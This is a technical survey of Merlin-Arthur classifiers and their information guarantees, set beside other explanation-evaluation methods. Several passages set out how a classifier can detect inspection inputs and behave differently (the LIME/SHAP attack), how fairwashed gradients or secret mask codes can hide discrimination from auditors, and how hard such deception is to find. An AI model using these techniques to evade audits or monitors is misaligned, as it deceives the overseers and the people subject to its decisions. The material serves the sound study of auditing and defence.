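| 99 fish, 99 fruits | 99 | 1/100 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.5 |

None of the selected features in the table carries any information, yet an auditor who left out κ would credit those in the last row with at least 0.86 bits. Replacing κ with something that grows more slowly would also fail. With √κ, for example, the penalty for soundness errors would shrink towards zero as n grows, and the formula would guarantee a precision close to 1. A better general bound therefore needs more information about the data or the players than these few numbers provide.

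### Errors measured on a finite test set

The theorem uses the true error rates, but an auditor has only a test set. Wäldchen and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true value. With probability at least 1 − η, each true error is at most the measured error plus

ε_sample = √( log(4/η) / (2N) ),

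where log is the natural logarithm. The 4 is there because four rates have to be right at once, completeness and soundness in each of two classes, and each may go wrong with probability η/4. The paper describes N as the size of the whole test set. However, it measures the errors separately in each class, so N should be the number of test inputs per class, or the number in the smaller class if they differ.

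The test set in Wäldchen and colleagues' census experiments held 9,826 records, split evenly between two classes. With N = 4,913 and η = 0.05, the correction is 2.1 percentage points, and halving it would take four times as many inputs. The correction raises measured errors of 10 per cent to 12.1 per cent and, with κ/α = 1, lowers the guaranteed information from 0.28 to 0.20 bits. With 1,000 test inputs per class, about what MNIST provides for each digit, the correction is 4.7 points and the guarantee falls to 0.13 bits.

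Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound when errors are rare. If Arthur made no mistakes on the 4,913 records of each class, the upper limit on each error rate would still be 2.1 per cent. With κ/α = 6, the guaranteed precision would be only 0.86. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution would lower the limit on each error rate to 0.09 per cent at the same confidence.

The correction also assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the players. If an auditor compares 20 saved versions on the same test set and keeps the best, 80 rates have to be right at once instead of four. Replacing the 4 in the formula with 80 raises the correction for the census data from 2.1 to 2.7 points. Testing the chosen version on a fresh test set would avoid this increase.

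### Biased data

Even an unlimited test set can differ from the world where people will use the classifier. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs in which water strongly indicates a boat. Outside this collection, water often appears without a boat.

For a feature z, let d_z be the difference between the probability of a class given z in the dataset and the same probability in the real world. A feature with a precision of at least 1 − δ in the dataset then has a real precision of at least

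1 − δ − d_z.

The theorem combines with Markov's inequality to limit how many inputs can have a selected feature that falls short of this. With a guaranteed average precision of 0.98, for example, at least 80 per cent of inputs have a selected feature whose precision in the dataset is 0.9 or better. If such a feature turns out to have a precision of only 0.5 in the real world, d_z must be at least 0.4. Wäldchen and colleagues conclude that a selected feature is either informative or misrepresented in the dataset. (Their formula for the share of inputs prints κα where the theorem has κ/α.)

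This can help someone find a fault in the data. If Merlin shows water for boats and the error rates are low, a person who knows that water is poor evidence of a boat can infer that the dataset contains too few pictures of empty water. The person needs that knowledge because the result doesn't determine which of the two explanations is right. The result also allows exceptions. In the example, up to a fifth of the inputs could have selected features that are neither precise nor misrepresented.

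Bias can also affect the error rates. To account for the difference between the error rates on the dataset and those in the real world, Wäldchen and colleagues add a second correction, ε_dist. It is the *total variation distance* between the dataset and the real distribution within a class, taken for the class where it is larger. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. It can't be calculated from the dataset alone, and it may be much larger than necessary. If every real photograph carried a faint trace of a camera that took none of the photographs in the dataset, the distance would be 1 and the bound would guarantee nothing, even if Arthur ignored the trace and his error rates stayed the same.

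### Two classes with certain labels

Like the theorem for a perfect Morgana, this one assumes two classes and a single true class for each input. Wäldchen and colleagues hope to relax both restrictions in later work.

*Neural Concept Verifier* extends the bound to more classes by splitting the task into two-class problems, each separating one class from all the others. Each problem has its own errors, κ, α and B. The resulting guarantees apply to questions such as "is this a 7 or not?" and don't directly bound the information about which of ten digits an image shows.

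Splitting the problem in this way also makes the classes unbalanced. With ten equally common classes, B is 9, and a feature must have an average precision above 0.9 for the formula to guarantee any information. Errors of 5 per cent with κ/α = 1 give just under 0.9, so they guarantee nothing here, although they guarantee 0.53 bits for two balanced classes. With the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, B is about 999 and the threshold is 0.999. *Neural Concept Verifier* gives this imbalance as one reason for not calculating numerical bounds in its experiments.

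Assuming that the whole input determines the class makes low precision easier to interpret, because a selected feature with low precision must then have left out something that matters. With uncertain labels, even the whole input can have low precision. Suppose doctors who read the same scan choose the more common of two diagnoses 90 per cent of the time. Two independent readings then agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A Merlin who showed the entire scan would have an average precision of 0.82, and an auditor could not tell from any choice of pixels how much of the shortfall came from the doctors.

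## Whether the unmeasured constants are small

An auditor can measure both error rates on a test set, but the bound also contains κ, the asymmetric feature correlation, and α, Morgana's success relative to Merlin's. Because κ is a property of the data, the Merlin-Arthur classifier still depends on an assumption about the data distribution, even though nobody has to model that distribution. *Neural Concept Verifier* presents this as a trade in which researchers accept two constants they generally cannot estimate so that they can measure two error rates instead of asking directly whether the features are informative.

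Wäldchen and colleagues assume that both constants are O(1), meaning that κ does not grow and α does not shrink towards zero as the inputs get larger. This puts no limit on their values for a particular dataset. For example, a κ of 100 would satisfy the assumption, but with α = 1 a soundness error of 1 per cent would then leave no guarantee. They acknowledge that they can't currently confirm that a dataset has a small κ. In their experiments on pairs of MNIST digits, the measured precision never fell below the bound, which is indirect evidence that the constants are small.

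### Upper limits on κ

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the largest number of features in any one input. Take a set F of features and consider the own-class inputs that contain at least one of them. From each of these inputs, pick the member of F with the largest ratio κ(z, F), and let f(z) be the share of inputs from which we pick z. We can pick z only from inputs that contain it, so f(z) is at most the share that contain z. That share is the denominator of κ(z, F), and therefore

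f(z) · κ(z, F) ≤ P( x contains z | x is in the other class and contains a member of F ).

Summing this over all z in F turns the left side into the average that defines κ. The right side becomes the average number of members of F in one of these other-class inputs, which can't exceed the number of features in an input. The fish and fruit dataset reaches this limit.

The limit is useful only if there are few possible features. If a feature is an image patch of fixed size and shape, an image with d pixels has at most about d of them. A 7-by-7 patch can occupy 484 positions in an MNIST image. With κ = 484 and a perfect Morgana, the bound guarantees information only if the soundness error is below about 0.2 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that both errors are this small, an auditor would need more than 2,100 test images per class, about twice what MNIST provides, with no mistakes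 on any of them.

If any set of pixels can be a feature, the limit rises to 2ᵈ, or about 10²³⁶ for MNIST. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example in which κ does grow exponentially. Class A contains every image with exactly m red pixels, and class B contains one image that is entirely red. Merlin shows the m red pixels of each class A image. Each of these features occurs in only one class A image, but the red image contains them all, so κ is the number of ways to choose m pixels out of d. If d is 20 and m is 10, κ is 184,756.

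The same example shows a problem with the limit in *Neural Concept Verifier*, which states that κ is at most the number of active concepts in an input. The paper's features are sets of concepts such as "small cube" or "metal sphere". The limit would be correct if Merlin showed one concept at a time, but Merlin shows a combination, so the limit has to count combinations. With 20 active concepts and features of 10 concepts each, it is again 184,756 instead of 20. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, Merlin picks 32 concepts from a vocabulary of about 10,000, which allows more than 10⁹² combinations.

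### Whether players could exploit a large κ

A large κ does no harm if Merlin and Arthur never find the features responsible for it, because the proof of the bound uses κ only for the features that Merlin sends successfully. Wäldchen and colleagues conjectured that such features are hard to find. Wäldchen proved a version of this conjecture by treating the search as a problem about graphs (networks of points joined by lines).

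The graph's points are the inputs in the class, the inputs outside it, and the features. A line joins each input to every feature it contains. Merlin assigns one feature to every input in the class, and Arthur decides which features to accept. The adversary is perfect, so Arthur fails on any input outside the class that contains a feature he accepts. Wäldchen then supposes that Merlin and Arthur collude to make the average precision of Merlin's features as low as possible while keeping the completeness and soundness errors below given limits.

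Wäldchen shows that an algorithm that always solved this problem efficiently could also be used to efficiently solve *densest-k-subgraph*, a well-known hard problem. The task there is to choose k points in a network so that as many lines as possible run between the chosen points.

1. Each point of the network becomes one input outside the class.
2. Each line becomes two inputs in the class, along with two features that both of them contain.
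3. One of these features is honest. It occurs in no other input, so its precision is 1.
4. The other is deceptive. It also occurs in the two outside inputs that stand for the ends of the line, so its precision is 0.5.
5. The limit on the completeness error is too low to allow even one failure, so Arthur has to accept everything Merlin sends.
6. The limit on the soundness error allows Arthur to fail on k outside inputs.

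Merlin wants to send as many deceptive features as possible, but together they may touch only k outside inputs. This amounts to choosing k points with as many lines as possible between them.

Suppose the network is a triangle a, b, c with a tail c–d–e–f, and k is 3. If Merlin chooses the triangle, three of the six lines get deceptive features and the average precision is 0.75. If he chooses c, d and e, two lines get deceptive features and the average precision is 0.83. The best choice is obvious here, but no efficient algorithm finds it in every large network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

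Finding a nearly optimal deception is also hard if the *Dense-vs-Random conjecture* is true. Roughly, this conjecture holds that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell a random network from one with an unusually dense part hidden in it. It implies that, for any ε > 0, no efficient algorithm can approximate densest-k-subgraph to within a factor of n^(1/4−ε) on a network of n points. The translation creates two features per line, and a network has at most about n²/2 lines, so the number of features m is at most about n². Wäldchen therefore concludes that no efficient algorithm can approximate the deception problem to within a factor of m^(1/8−ε), where the factor applies to the imprecision (1 minus the average precision).

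Wäldchen warns that this does not yet rule out deception. An auditor can calculate the precision of Merlin's features as a set from the two error rates, and would like to conclude that the average precision of single features is close to it. But in the worst case, the imprecision of single features can exceed that of the set by a factor of order m, and hardness divides this factor by only m^(1/8). With 100 million features, m^(1/8) is 10. In a fish and fruit dataset of that size, the set would have an imprecision of about 10⁻⁸ and the single features 0.5. Dividing 0.5 by 10 gives 0.05, which is still five million times the imprecision the auditor calculated.

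An imprecision of 0.05 would be acceptable in practice, but Wäldchen's conclusion that Merlin's features "will be far from uninformative" is too strong, because the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that every efficient algorithm fails on some datasets, but the fish and fruit dataset is not one of them, since the deceptive strategy there is easy to find. Wäldchen makes the general point using classification, which is also NP-hard in the worst case although neural networks routinely learn to do it. A result about typical datasets would be more convincing, but it would require knowing which features real inputs share, which Wäldchen recommends studying. The Dense-vs-Random conjecture might help, since it already concerns random networks.

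Wäldchen also considers a company that accepts a certain low precision and wants the smallest possible soundness error, so that an auditor notices nothing. Under a stronger conjecture, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an error within a factor of m^(1/4−ε) of the smallest possible. With 100 million features, this factor is about 100. If the smallest possible error were 10⁻⁸, an error 100 times larger would still pass any realistic audit.

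Both papers also argue that a deceptive strategy has to generalise, because Merlin and Arthur develop their strategy on training data and an auditor measures the error rates on test data. This should exclude codes that depend on an intricate list of memorised pixel sets, but it doesn't exclude codes with a simple rule. "Any fish means class A" applies to new images, and so does "m red pixels mean class A", even though κ is exponentially large in that example.

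### Features that Morgana cannot find

A small α can defeat the guarantee even if κ is 1. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a case from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total. Every image in class A has exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to s. For each of these images, class B has an image with many non-zero pixels, including the same k values in the same places.

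Merlin shows all k non-zero pixels of a class A image, and any k + 1 non-zero pixels of a class B image. Arthur answers "A" if the visible values add up to s, "B" if k + 1 values are visible, and "don't know" otherwise. Arthur is always right, even though each feature that Merlin shows for class A occurs once in each class and so carries no information.

To expose this, Morgana has to find k pixels in a class B image that add up to s. With 60 non-zero pixels and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10¹⁵ sets to try. Merlin doesn't have to search, because the right pixels are the only non-zero ones in a class A image. The measured soundness error and α are therefore both close to 0. An auditor who assumed α was 1 would calculate an average precision near 1. The true figure is 0.75, because the features for class B have a precision of 1 and those for class A have a precision of 0.5.

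The example is artificial because it needs pixel values with many digits. Subset-sum can be solved quickly when the numbers are small, as they are in ordinary images. Wäldchen and colleagues expect that in most real data, the rest of the image has only a weak effect on how hard a feature is to find. They suggest making Morgana's algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's, for instance by giving an optimiser more steps or starting points.

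*Neural Concept Verifier* uses the same network design for both selectors and treats this as heuristic evidence that α is close to 1. But the subset-sum example is a problem even for two identical selectors, because a selector that looks for non-zero pixels succeeds in class A and fails in class B, whichever player uses it.

Random search is one method for which α has a simple lower limit. Suppose an input has K features, only one of which would fool Arthur, and Morgana tries n different features at random. The chance that the right one is among them is n/K. If Morgana may pick the same feature twice, it is 1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ, which is close to n/K when n is much smaller than K. Merlin's success rate is at most 1, so α is at least about n/K. (Wäldchen and colleagues print the ratio as K/n, which would mean that Morgana gets worse with more tries.)

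If Morgana randomly tries 100 of the 484 patches of an MNIST image, α is at least 0.21. Since κ is at most 484, this only shows that κ/α is at most about 2,300. If the features are instead masks of 50 arbitrary pixels, a million tries guarantee only that α is at least 10⁻⁷³. Random search therefore gives a useful limit only when Morgana could try nearly all the features.

### The auditor's Morgana

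Wäldchen and colleagues propose that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, for example in hiring. An auditor would take the system's past decisions as the true classes. Arthur made those decisions from Merlin's features, so the completeness error is zero by definition. The auditor would then attack Arthur with their own Morgana. If the attack rarely succeeds, Merlin's features must be the basis of the decisions, and the auditor can inspect them for race, sex or close substitutes.

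The census experiment with a penalty for showing a person's sex suggests what such an inspection might find. The classifier had to accept only men, and Merlin could show it one column. When the researchers raised the penalty and required a soundness of at least 90 per cent, accuracy fell to 45 per cent, so the discrimination had effectively stopped. They had removed the columns for marital status and relationship, which are closely tied to sex. With these columns restored, accuracy reached 71 per cent, mostly because Merlin showed the relationship column. This is consistent with the theory, since that column is informative about sex, but somebody still has to decide whether using it counts as discrimination.

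Both constants have usable limits in a table like this. After the removals, each record has 11 columns, and each column is one feature, so κ is at most 11. A Morgana that tries all 11 is perfect, so α is at least 1. With balanced classes and no completeness error, a soundness error of 1 per cent then guarantees an average precision of at least 0.90. A soundness error of 10 per cent, the most that the experiment allowed, guarantees nothing. The limits worsen quickly when Merlin can show more columns. If he shows seven of 14, κ could be as high as 3,432, and the soundness error would have to be below 0.03 per cent to guarantee anything.

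Wäldchen and colleagues say that, for larger inputs, the audit depends on whether the auditor's Morgana has as much computing power as the company's Merlin. Equal computing power may not be enough if the company designs Merlin and Arthur together. Suppose Arthur answers "A" whenever one secret set of 50 pixel positions is visible, "B" for a second secret set, and "don't know" for everything else. Merlin knows both sets, but Morgana would have to find one among more than 10⁷⁹ possible sets. The auditor would therefore measure a soundness error near zero, even though the right mask would fool Arthur on every image.

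An auditor who can see Merlin's selections can defend against this code simply by trying Merlin's masks on inputs from the other class. Any audit should probably include this test, because the theorem only requires Morgana to find features that Merlin uses. The test works less well against a code in which the right mask also depends on the visible values, since a mask copied from one input may then mean nothing in another.

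### Measuring the constants

*Neural Concept Verifier* estimates neither constant, and no published work appears to measure either on complex data. Calculating κ from its definition would require knowing how often each feature occurs in each class. Anyone who knew this could calculate the precision directly, without the bound.

The proof of the upper limit on κ suggests a more practical measurement. Let N be the average number of features in an other-class input that would make Arthur name the own class, taking the larger value over the two choices of own class. For balanced classes, the same counting argument gives

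average precision ≥ 1 − εc − N / (1 − εc + N).

This is the earlier bound with N in place of κ εs/α. The constants κ and α don't appear because N counts every feature that would fool Arthur, whether or not Morgana finds it. In the fish and fruit dataset, one image in seven contains six such features, so N is 6/7 and the formula gives 0.36, the same as the original bound with κ = 6.

To measure N, an auditor must show Arthur every feature of every test input. For 7-by-7 patches on MNIST-sized images, this takes 484 calls per image. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the images in each class contain patches that fool Arthur, with an average of 20 overlapping patches in each. N is then 0.1, and a completeness error of 2 per cent guarantees an average precision of 0.89. Using the general limit of 484 for κ would leave no guarantee. Estimating N requires a large test set, because a few images with hundreds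 of misleading patches could dominate the average.

This method is not feasible for arbitrary sets of pixels. Researchers could instead test the bound on artificial images from a program whose conditional distribution they know, which would let them calculate the true precision. For example, if both errors were 5 per cent and the true average precision were 0.80, κ/α would have to be at least about 3.4. Such experiments can show that κ/α is large but can't prove that it is small, because the players may not have used the worst features. They would be most useful on data without small, informative features, where Merlin has the strongest reason to use a code.

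Deiseroth and colleagues come closest to testing whether α is small. Their Merlin and Morgana choose which sentences of a document to hide, both using a ranking obtained by hiding one sentence at a time and recording how much the probability of the right answer falls. The researchers report that the resulting choices agree closely with those from an exhaustive search. An exhaustive search is possible only for short documents, since 40 sentences already allow more than a trillion selections. The comparison also doesn't measure α, which depends on how often Morgana succeeds on inputs that contain one of Merlin's features.

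A more direct test would be to plant such features by copying patches that Merlin has used successfully into images of the other class. Researchers could then measure how often Morgana fools Arthur with these images, and divide that by how often Merlin convinces Arthur in the original class. A low ratio would be a clear warning, but a high ratio would be weaker evidence, because a pasted patch may stand out from its surroundings and be easier to find than one that occurs there naturally.

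## Whether masked inputs undermine the explanation

To hide part of a photograph from a network, we have to fill the gap with something. The result is usually an *off-distribution input*, a kind of image that never occurs in the data, and the network's output on it may be no guide to how it handles ordinary photographs.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured the size of this effect on ImageNet. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each image with the average colour. A network trained on normal images was 76.7 per cent accurate on normal images and 0.5 per cent accurate on the altered ones. A network of the same design trained on altered images reached 63.5 per cent on them. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore held most of the information, and the first network failed mainly because the altered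 images were unlike its training data.

### Classifiers that behave differently under inspection

A dishonest company could exploit this gap between real and artificial inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how. LIME, an earlier method by the researchers who developed Anchors, makes many random changes to an input, records the classifier's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. Kernel SHAP fills hidden columns without regard to the visible ones. Both methods therefore learn about the classifier mostly from artificial records. The researchers built a classifier of the form

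e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise,

where f decides by race or sex alone and ψ uses a harmless column. To tell the two kinds of input apart, they trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on real records and on records that LIME or SHAP might generate.

They tested the attack on three datasets: COMPAS (defendants' risk of reoffending), Communities and Crime (crime rates in US communities), and German Credit (loan applicants). The table shows how often each method failed to rank the sensitive column first when ψ used one harmless column. Its last column shows how often the classifier built to fool SHAP made the same decision as f on real records.

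| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Decisions unchanged in the SHAP attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit | 91% | 85% | 80% |

In the attack on LIME, the classifier agreed with f on every real record. Fooling SHAP was harder. SHAP's artificial records keep some of the original columns, which probably makes them harder to recognise. The classifier sends any real record that the detector mistakes for an artificial one to ψ, so on Communities and Crime it disagreed with f on a quarter of the real records. Because the attack depends entirely on the detector, both methods found the bias when the detector could not separate real from artificial records.

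Methods that never hide anything can have the same weakness. A gradient explanation scores each component by how fast the output changes when that component alone changes slightly, and such a change often leads away from the data too. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, give the example of a bank that scores loan applicants by

0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income,

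with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient is (0.9, 0.1), which exposes the discrimination. Now the bank adds a third column, the tax each applicant pays, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity 0.4 × income − tax is zero for every applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing a single decision. The gradient becomes 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and the decisions appear to rest on money. They still depend mainly on gender, because no real applicant's income changes while the tax stays fixed.

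The general theorem applies to data on a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space. For any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier with identical outputs on the data whose gradient explanation, after rescaling, differs from the target by a mean squared error of at most d/D. This ratio is small for images, since most ways of changing individual pixels don't produce another realistic image. The researchers also trained image networks whose explanations showed the number 42 whatever the picture, and the networks' accuracy changed by only about 0.2 per cent.

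Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that points away from the data. For the bank, this gives about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, with or without the manipulation. But the correction requires knowing which directions stay within the data, which brings back the problem of modelling the data. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, they had to train a generative network and spend about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe the same task for ImageNet as expensive and challenging.

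### Retraining on masked inputs

Hooker and colleagues handle off-distribution inputs by training on them. Their test, *remove and retrain* (ROAR), replaces the pixels that an explanation method ranks highest in each training and test image with the average colour, then trains a new network from scratch on the modified training set. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should do badly.

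An artificial dataset with 16 columns, only four of them informative, shows why retraining matters. The researchers removed the uninformative columns first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, so this useless ranking looked good. When they retrained the model, accuracy held until 75 per cent of the columns were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

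On three large image collections, several popular methods did no better than a random ranking of pixels. These included plain gradients and integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Only two methods clearly beat the random ranking, and both combine the explanations of many noisy copies of an image. However, Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluate a different network from the one the explanations describe. If two parts of an image carry the same information, the new network can learn to use the second part after the first is removed, even if the original network relied only on the first.

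Retraining also lets the network learn from the shape of the mask. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, and ROAR removes it. But the hole is where the object was, so the retrained network can still predict the class, and ROAR gives the good explanation a bad score.

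They separate this effect from the information in the pixels. Let x′ be the image after removal and filling. Then

I(class; x′) = I(class; x′ | mask) + I(class; mask) − I(class; mask | x′).

The test should measure the first term on the right. The second term is what the mask reveals about the class, and the third is the part of that information that x′ does not already supply. If the filler has a recognisable colour, anyone can reconstruct the mask from x′. The third term is then zero, and everything the mask reveals about the class counts towards the result.

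The leak can be very large. On CIFAR-10, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, and it reached almost 80 per cent accuracy for one explanation method, compared with 85 per cent for a network trained on the full images. A small additional network could identify almost all the filled pixels when the filler was a fixed colour.

The researchers hid the mask by replacing each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The resulting test, ROAD, gives more consistent results. A fair test should rank explanation methods similarly whether it removes the most or the least important pixels first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed filler and retraining, and 0.61 with the new filler. With the new filler, retraining also made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD leaves it out and needs less than 1 per cent of the computing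 time.

The shape of a mask can affect the score even when it carries no information about the classifier. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred the maps that explanation methods produce before choosing which pixels to remove. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't add information about how the network works. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78, probably because blurred maps remove connected regions, which neighbouring pixels can't replace. On a collection of bird photographs, accuracy was 71 per cent after half the pixels were removed at random, but 28 per cent after one random rectangle of the same area was removed.

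*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) adds a trigger to a clean image, then tests an explanation by restoring the original values of the pixels that the explanation highlights. The replacements are realistic, unlike artificial fillers, and the right answer is known, but both advantages apply only to evidence that the researchers have planted.

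### What Morgana changes

Merlin-Arthur training also makes masked inputs part of the training data, but with Morgana there to stop the mask from becoming a code.

Wäldchen and colleagues argue that this protects their classifier from the attack on LIME and SHAP. Merlin only receives real inputs, so changing his behaviour on artificial ones has no effect. Arthur might instead react oddly to certain features. If no real input contains them, Merlin can't send them, so the reaction has no effect. If real inputs of the wrong class contain them, Morgana can send them too, and every wrong answer she obtains raises the soundness error. The precision in the guarantee is also defined only over real inputs that contain the feature, not over artificial completions.

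The hidden pixels still need a value. The MNIST experiments used 0.3, a dark grey if black is 0 and white is 1. The digits are white on black, so Merlin could draw a black figure on a grey background by showing only selected background pixels. Independent filling produced an artificial cat from a black image in the same way. But here Morgana can draw the same figure from any image of the other class that is black in those places. Arthur can therefore safely treat the figure as evidence only if such images are rare, in which case the black pixels are informative.

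The proof does not depend on the choice of filler. With a fixed value, the feature completely determines Arthur's input, so he gives the same answer whenever he receives the same feature, as the theorem requires. Random values drawn afresh for each image can change his answer to the same feature, but an auditor can prevent this by using the same random background for every image. A poor filler may still make Arthur's task harder, raising the error rates and weakening the guarantee.

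A detector like the one Slack and colleagues trained is still a threat if Morgana is weak. Suppose Merlin's masks are smooth patches and Morgana's are scattered pixels. Arthur could answer "don't know" to scattered pixels and keep a code for smooth patches. A strong Morgana would switch to smooth patches and expose the code. If her search never finds smooth patches, α is low and the code persists. Wäldchen and colleagues' argument against off-distribution manipulation therefore depends on how strong the attack on Arthur is.

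A more basic limitation is that the guarantee describes Arthur, whereas LIME and SHAP explain a classifier that already exists. An ordinary network can't simply take Arthur's place, because it has no "don't know" answer and no training on masked inputs, so Morgana would probably fool it often. A company could train a new Arthur to reproduce the network's decisions, and Merlin's features would then be informative about those decisions. But the network might base its decisions on other parts of the input, just as a classifier can recognise ships by the water around them. To get the full benefit, the company would have to let Merlin and Arthur make the decisions, but Wäldchen and colleagues accept that ordinary classifiers may be more accurate or easier to train.

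### Hiding a person's sex

Wäldchen and colleagues tested resistance to manipulation on the census data. They imagined an employer who wants to hire only men and hide the reason, so they made sex the class that Arthur has to name. They removed marital status and relationship from the data, and Merlin could show Arthur one of the remaining 11 columns, which included sex.

Arthur was a small network with one hidden layer of 50 units, and both selectors were optimisers. After 100 passes through the data on complete records, Arthur trained for another 20 with Merlin and Morgana. To give Merlin a reason to hide the sex column, the researchers changed his loss to

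L′_Merlin = L_Merlin + β · (weight of the sex column in the mask),

where a larger β means a heavier penalty. They compared training without Morgana (γ = 0) with training in which her part of Arthur's loss had a weight of γ = 0.67. In the second case, they kept the version with the highest completeness among those with a soundness of at least 90 per cent.

| Weight on Morgana, γ | Penalty, β | What Merlin shows | Share of right answers |
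| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | Sex | High |
| 0 | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | High |
| 0.67 | 3.5 | Sex | High |
| 0.67 | 10 | Other columns | 45% |

In the second row, the explanation looks harmless, but Arthur can infer the person's sex from which column Merlin shows. Morgana can expose this code by showing a man's hours or a woman's education. When Arthur has to resist her, Merlin goes back to showing the sex column despite a moderate penalty. A penalty of 10 keeps that column hidden, but Arthur then gives the right answer less than half the time.

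Wäldchen and colleagues describe 45 per cent as close to chance and conclude that the discrimination has stopped. The comparison with chance is rough because Arthur can also decline to answer. Morgana has only 11 columns to try, so a soundness of 90 per cent suggests that Arthur rarely named the wrong sex and most of his failures were "don't know". When he did answer, he may have been right much more often than wrong, using columns that really are related to sex. So the result shows more clearly that the code stopped working than that Arthur had no evidence left.

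When the researchers restored the two missing columns and kept the penalty at 10, accuracy was 71 per cent, mostly because of the relationship column. An entry such as "husband" or "wife" reveals a person's sex, so the explanation accurately reflects the evidence even though it never includes the sex column.

For comparison, the researchers tried to hide the sex column from six methods that explain a finished network: Integrated Gradients, Saliency, DeepLift, DeepShap, Guided Backpropagation, and Input X Gradient. They first trained a network with Arthur's design to predict sex from all the columns at once. It was right every time, and all six methods ranked sex as the most important column. Without the sex column, a network was right 75 per cent of the time, and the methods mainly highlighted education and working hours.

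Next, they put the sex column back and trained a separate network for each method, adding a loss term that rewarded a low score for sex and high scores for everything else. These networks were still about 98 per cent accurate, above the 75 per cent possible without the sex column, so they must have used it. Yet none of the six explanations strongly highlighted it.

The two experiments differ in what the classifier receives. An ordinary network receives every column whatever its explanation shows, so the manipulation only has to change the scores. Arthur receives only the column that Merlin shows, so hiding sex from the explanation also hides it from Arthur. The choice of column is then the only way to pass him information secretly, and Morgana attacks it. She can try every option because only one column is visible, so the experiment doesn't show how well the defence would hold for images.

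### Explanations that hold for every filling

Researchers in formal verification take a stricter approach to artificial inputs. They require the classifier's answer to stay the same for every possible filling, however unrealistic. Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, define an *abductive explanation* of an input x as a set S of components such that, for every x′ in an allowed region around x,

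if x′ agrees with x on S, then x′ gets the same class as x.

If the region includes all possible inputs, the feature has a precision of 1 for the classifier's output, whatever the data distribution. This guarantee applies to an existing network and a single input, and it requires no test set, adversary or assumption about κ or α. It would also expose a classifier that recognises ships by the water, because replacing the water would change the output.

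The bank's trick with the tax column also fails to remove gender from the explanation, but it adds columns that matter only for impossible applicants. Suppose income lies between −1 and 1. If the original classifier rejects a woman, her gender alone is a valid explanation, because income can never outweigh it. With the manipulated classifier, a valid explanation must include gender, income and tax, since changing any one of them while the other two stay fixed can reverse the decision.

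A standard algorithm finds a small explanation by going through the components one at a time. It lets the current component vary together with all those it has already freed, and a verifier looks for a combination of values that changes the class. If the verifier proves that none exists, the component is irrelevant and stays free. Otherwise it becomes part of the explanation. The result is *minimal*, meaning that every component in it is necessary, though a smaller explanation with different components may exist.

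This takes up to 784 queries for an MNIST image, and each query is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) states that minimal explanations are difficult to compute beyond small networks with tens of such activations or inputs with few dimensions. On larger networks, the verifier often runs out of time. The usual algorithm then adds the component being tested to the explanation as a precaution, even if it is irrelevant.

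They illustrate the result with a handwritten digit and a network with about 230,000 activations. They consider the standard explanation too large to be meaningful because it covers so much of the image. Their alternative separates the pixels for which the verifier found a change of class from those for which it ran out of time. The first group covers a small part of the image and suggests how the digit could turn into another one. But the guarantee requires fixing the undecided pixels too, so the new definition makes the explanation easier to read without making the guaranteed part small.

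Boumazouza and colleagues reduce the computing time by testing many components at once. This is risky because two pixels can each be irrelevant alone but change the class together. Their method therefore calculates an upper limit on the combined effect of a group and frees the group only if that limit is low enough. It produced the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet, a common type of deep image network, on CIFAR-10. However, the method may keep pixels that an exact verifier would free, because the limit can be higher than the true effect.

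Allowing a small share of fillings to change the class doesn't remove these problems. Wäldchen and colleagues point to an algorithm by Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) that finds such approximate explanations efficiently. But the explanation size it guarantees grows so quickly with the number of pixels that, for reasonably large images, it guarantees only features that include the whole image.

Both *FAME* and De Palma and colleagues' work also make the task easier by limiting how much the hidden pixels can change. In the digit example, each pixel may change by at most 0.25. Two handwritten fours that share 50 pixels will usually differ by much more than this elsewhere, since one has white strokes where the other is black. The proof for one therefore doesn't cover the other, and the explanation has no guaranteed precision on real digits. To guarantee precision, the verifier would have to allow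 each hidden pixel its full range, which can never make the explanation smaller. Merlin can show smaller features because they need to be informative only on real inputs, but his guarantee is an average over the data and depends on κ and α.

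## How loose the bounds are

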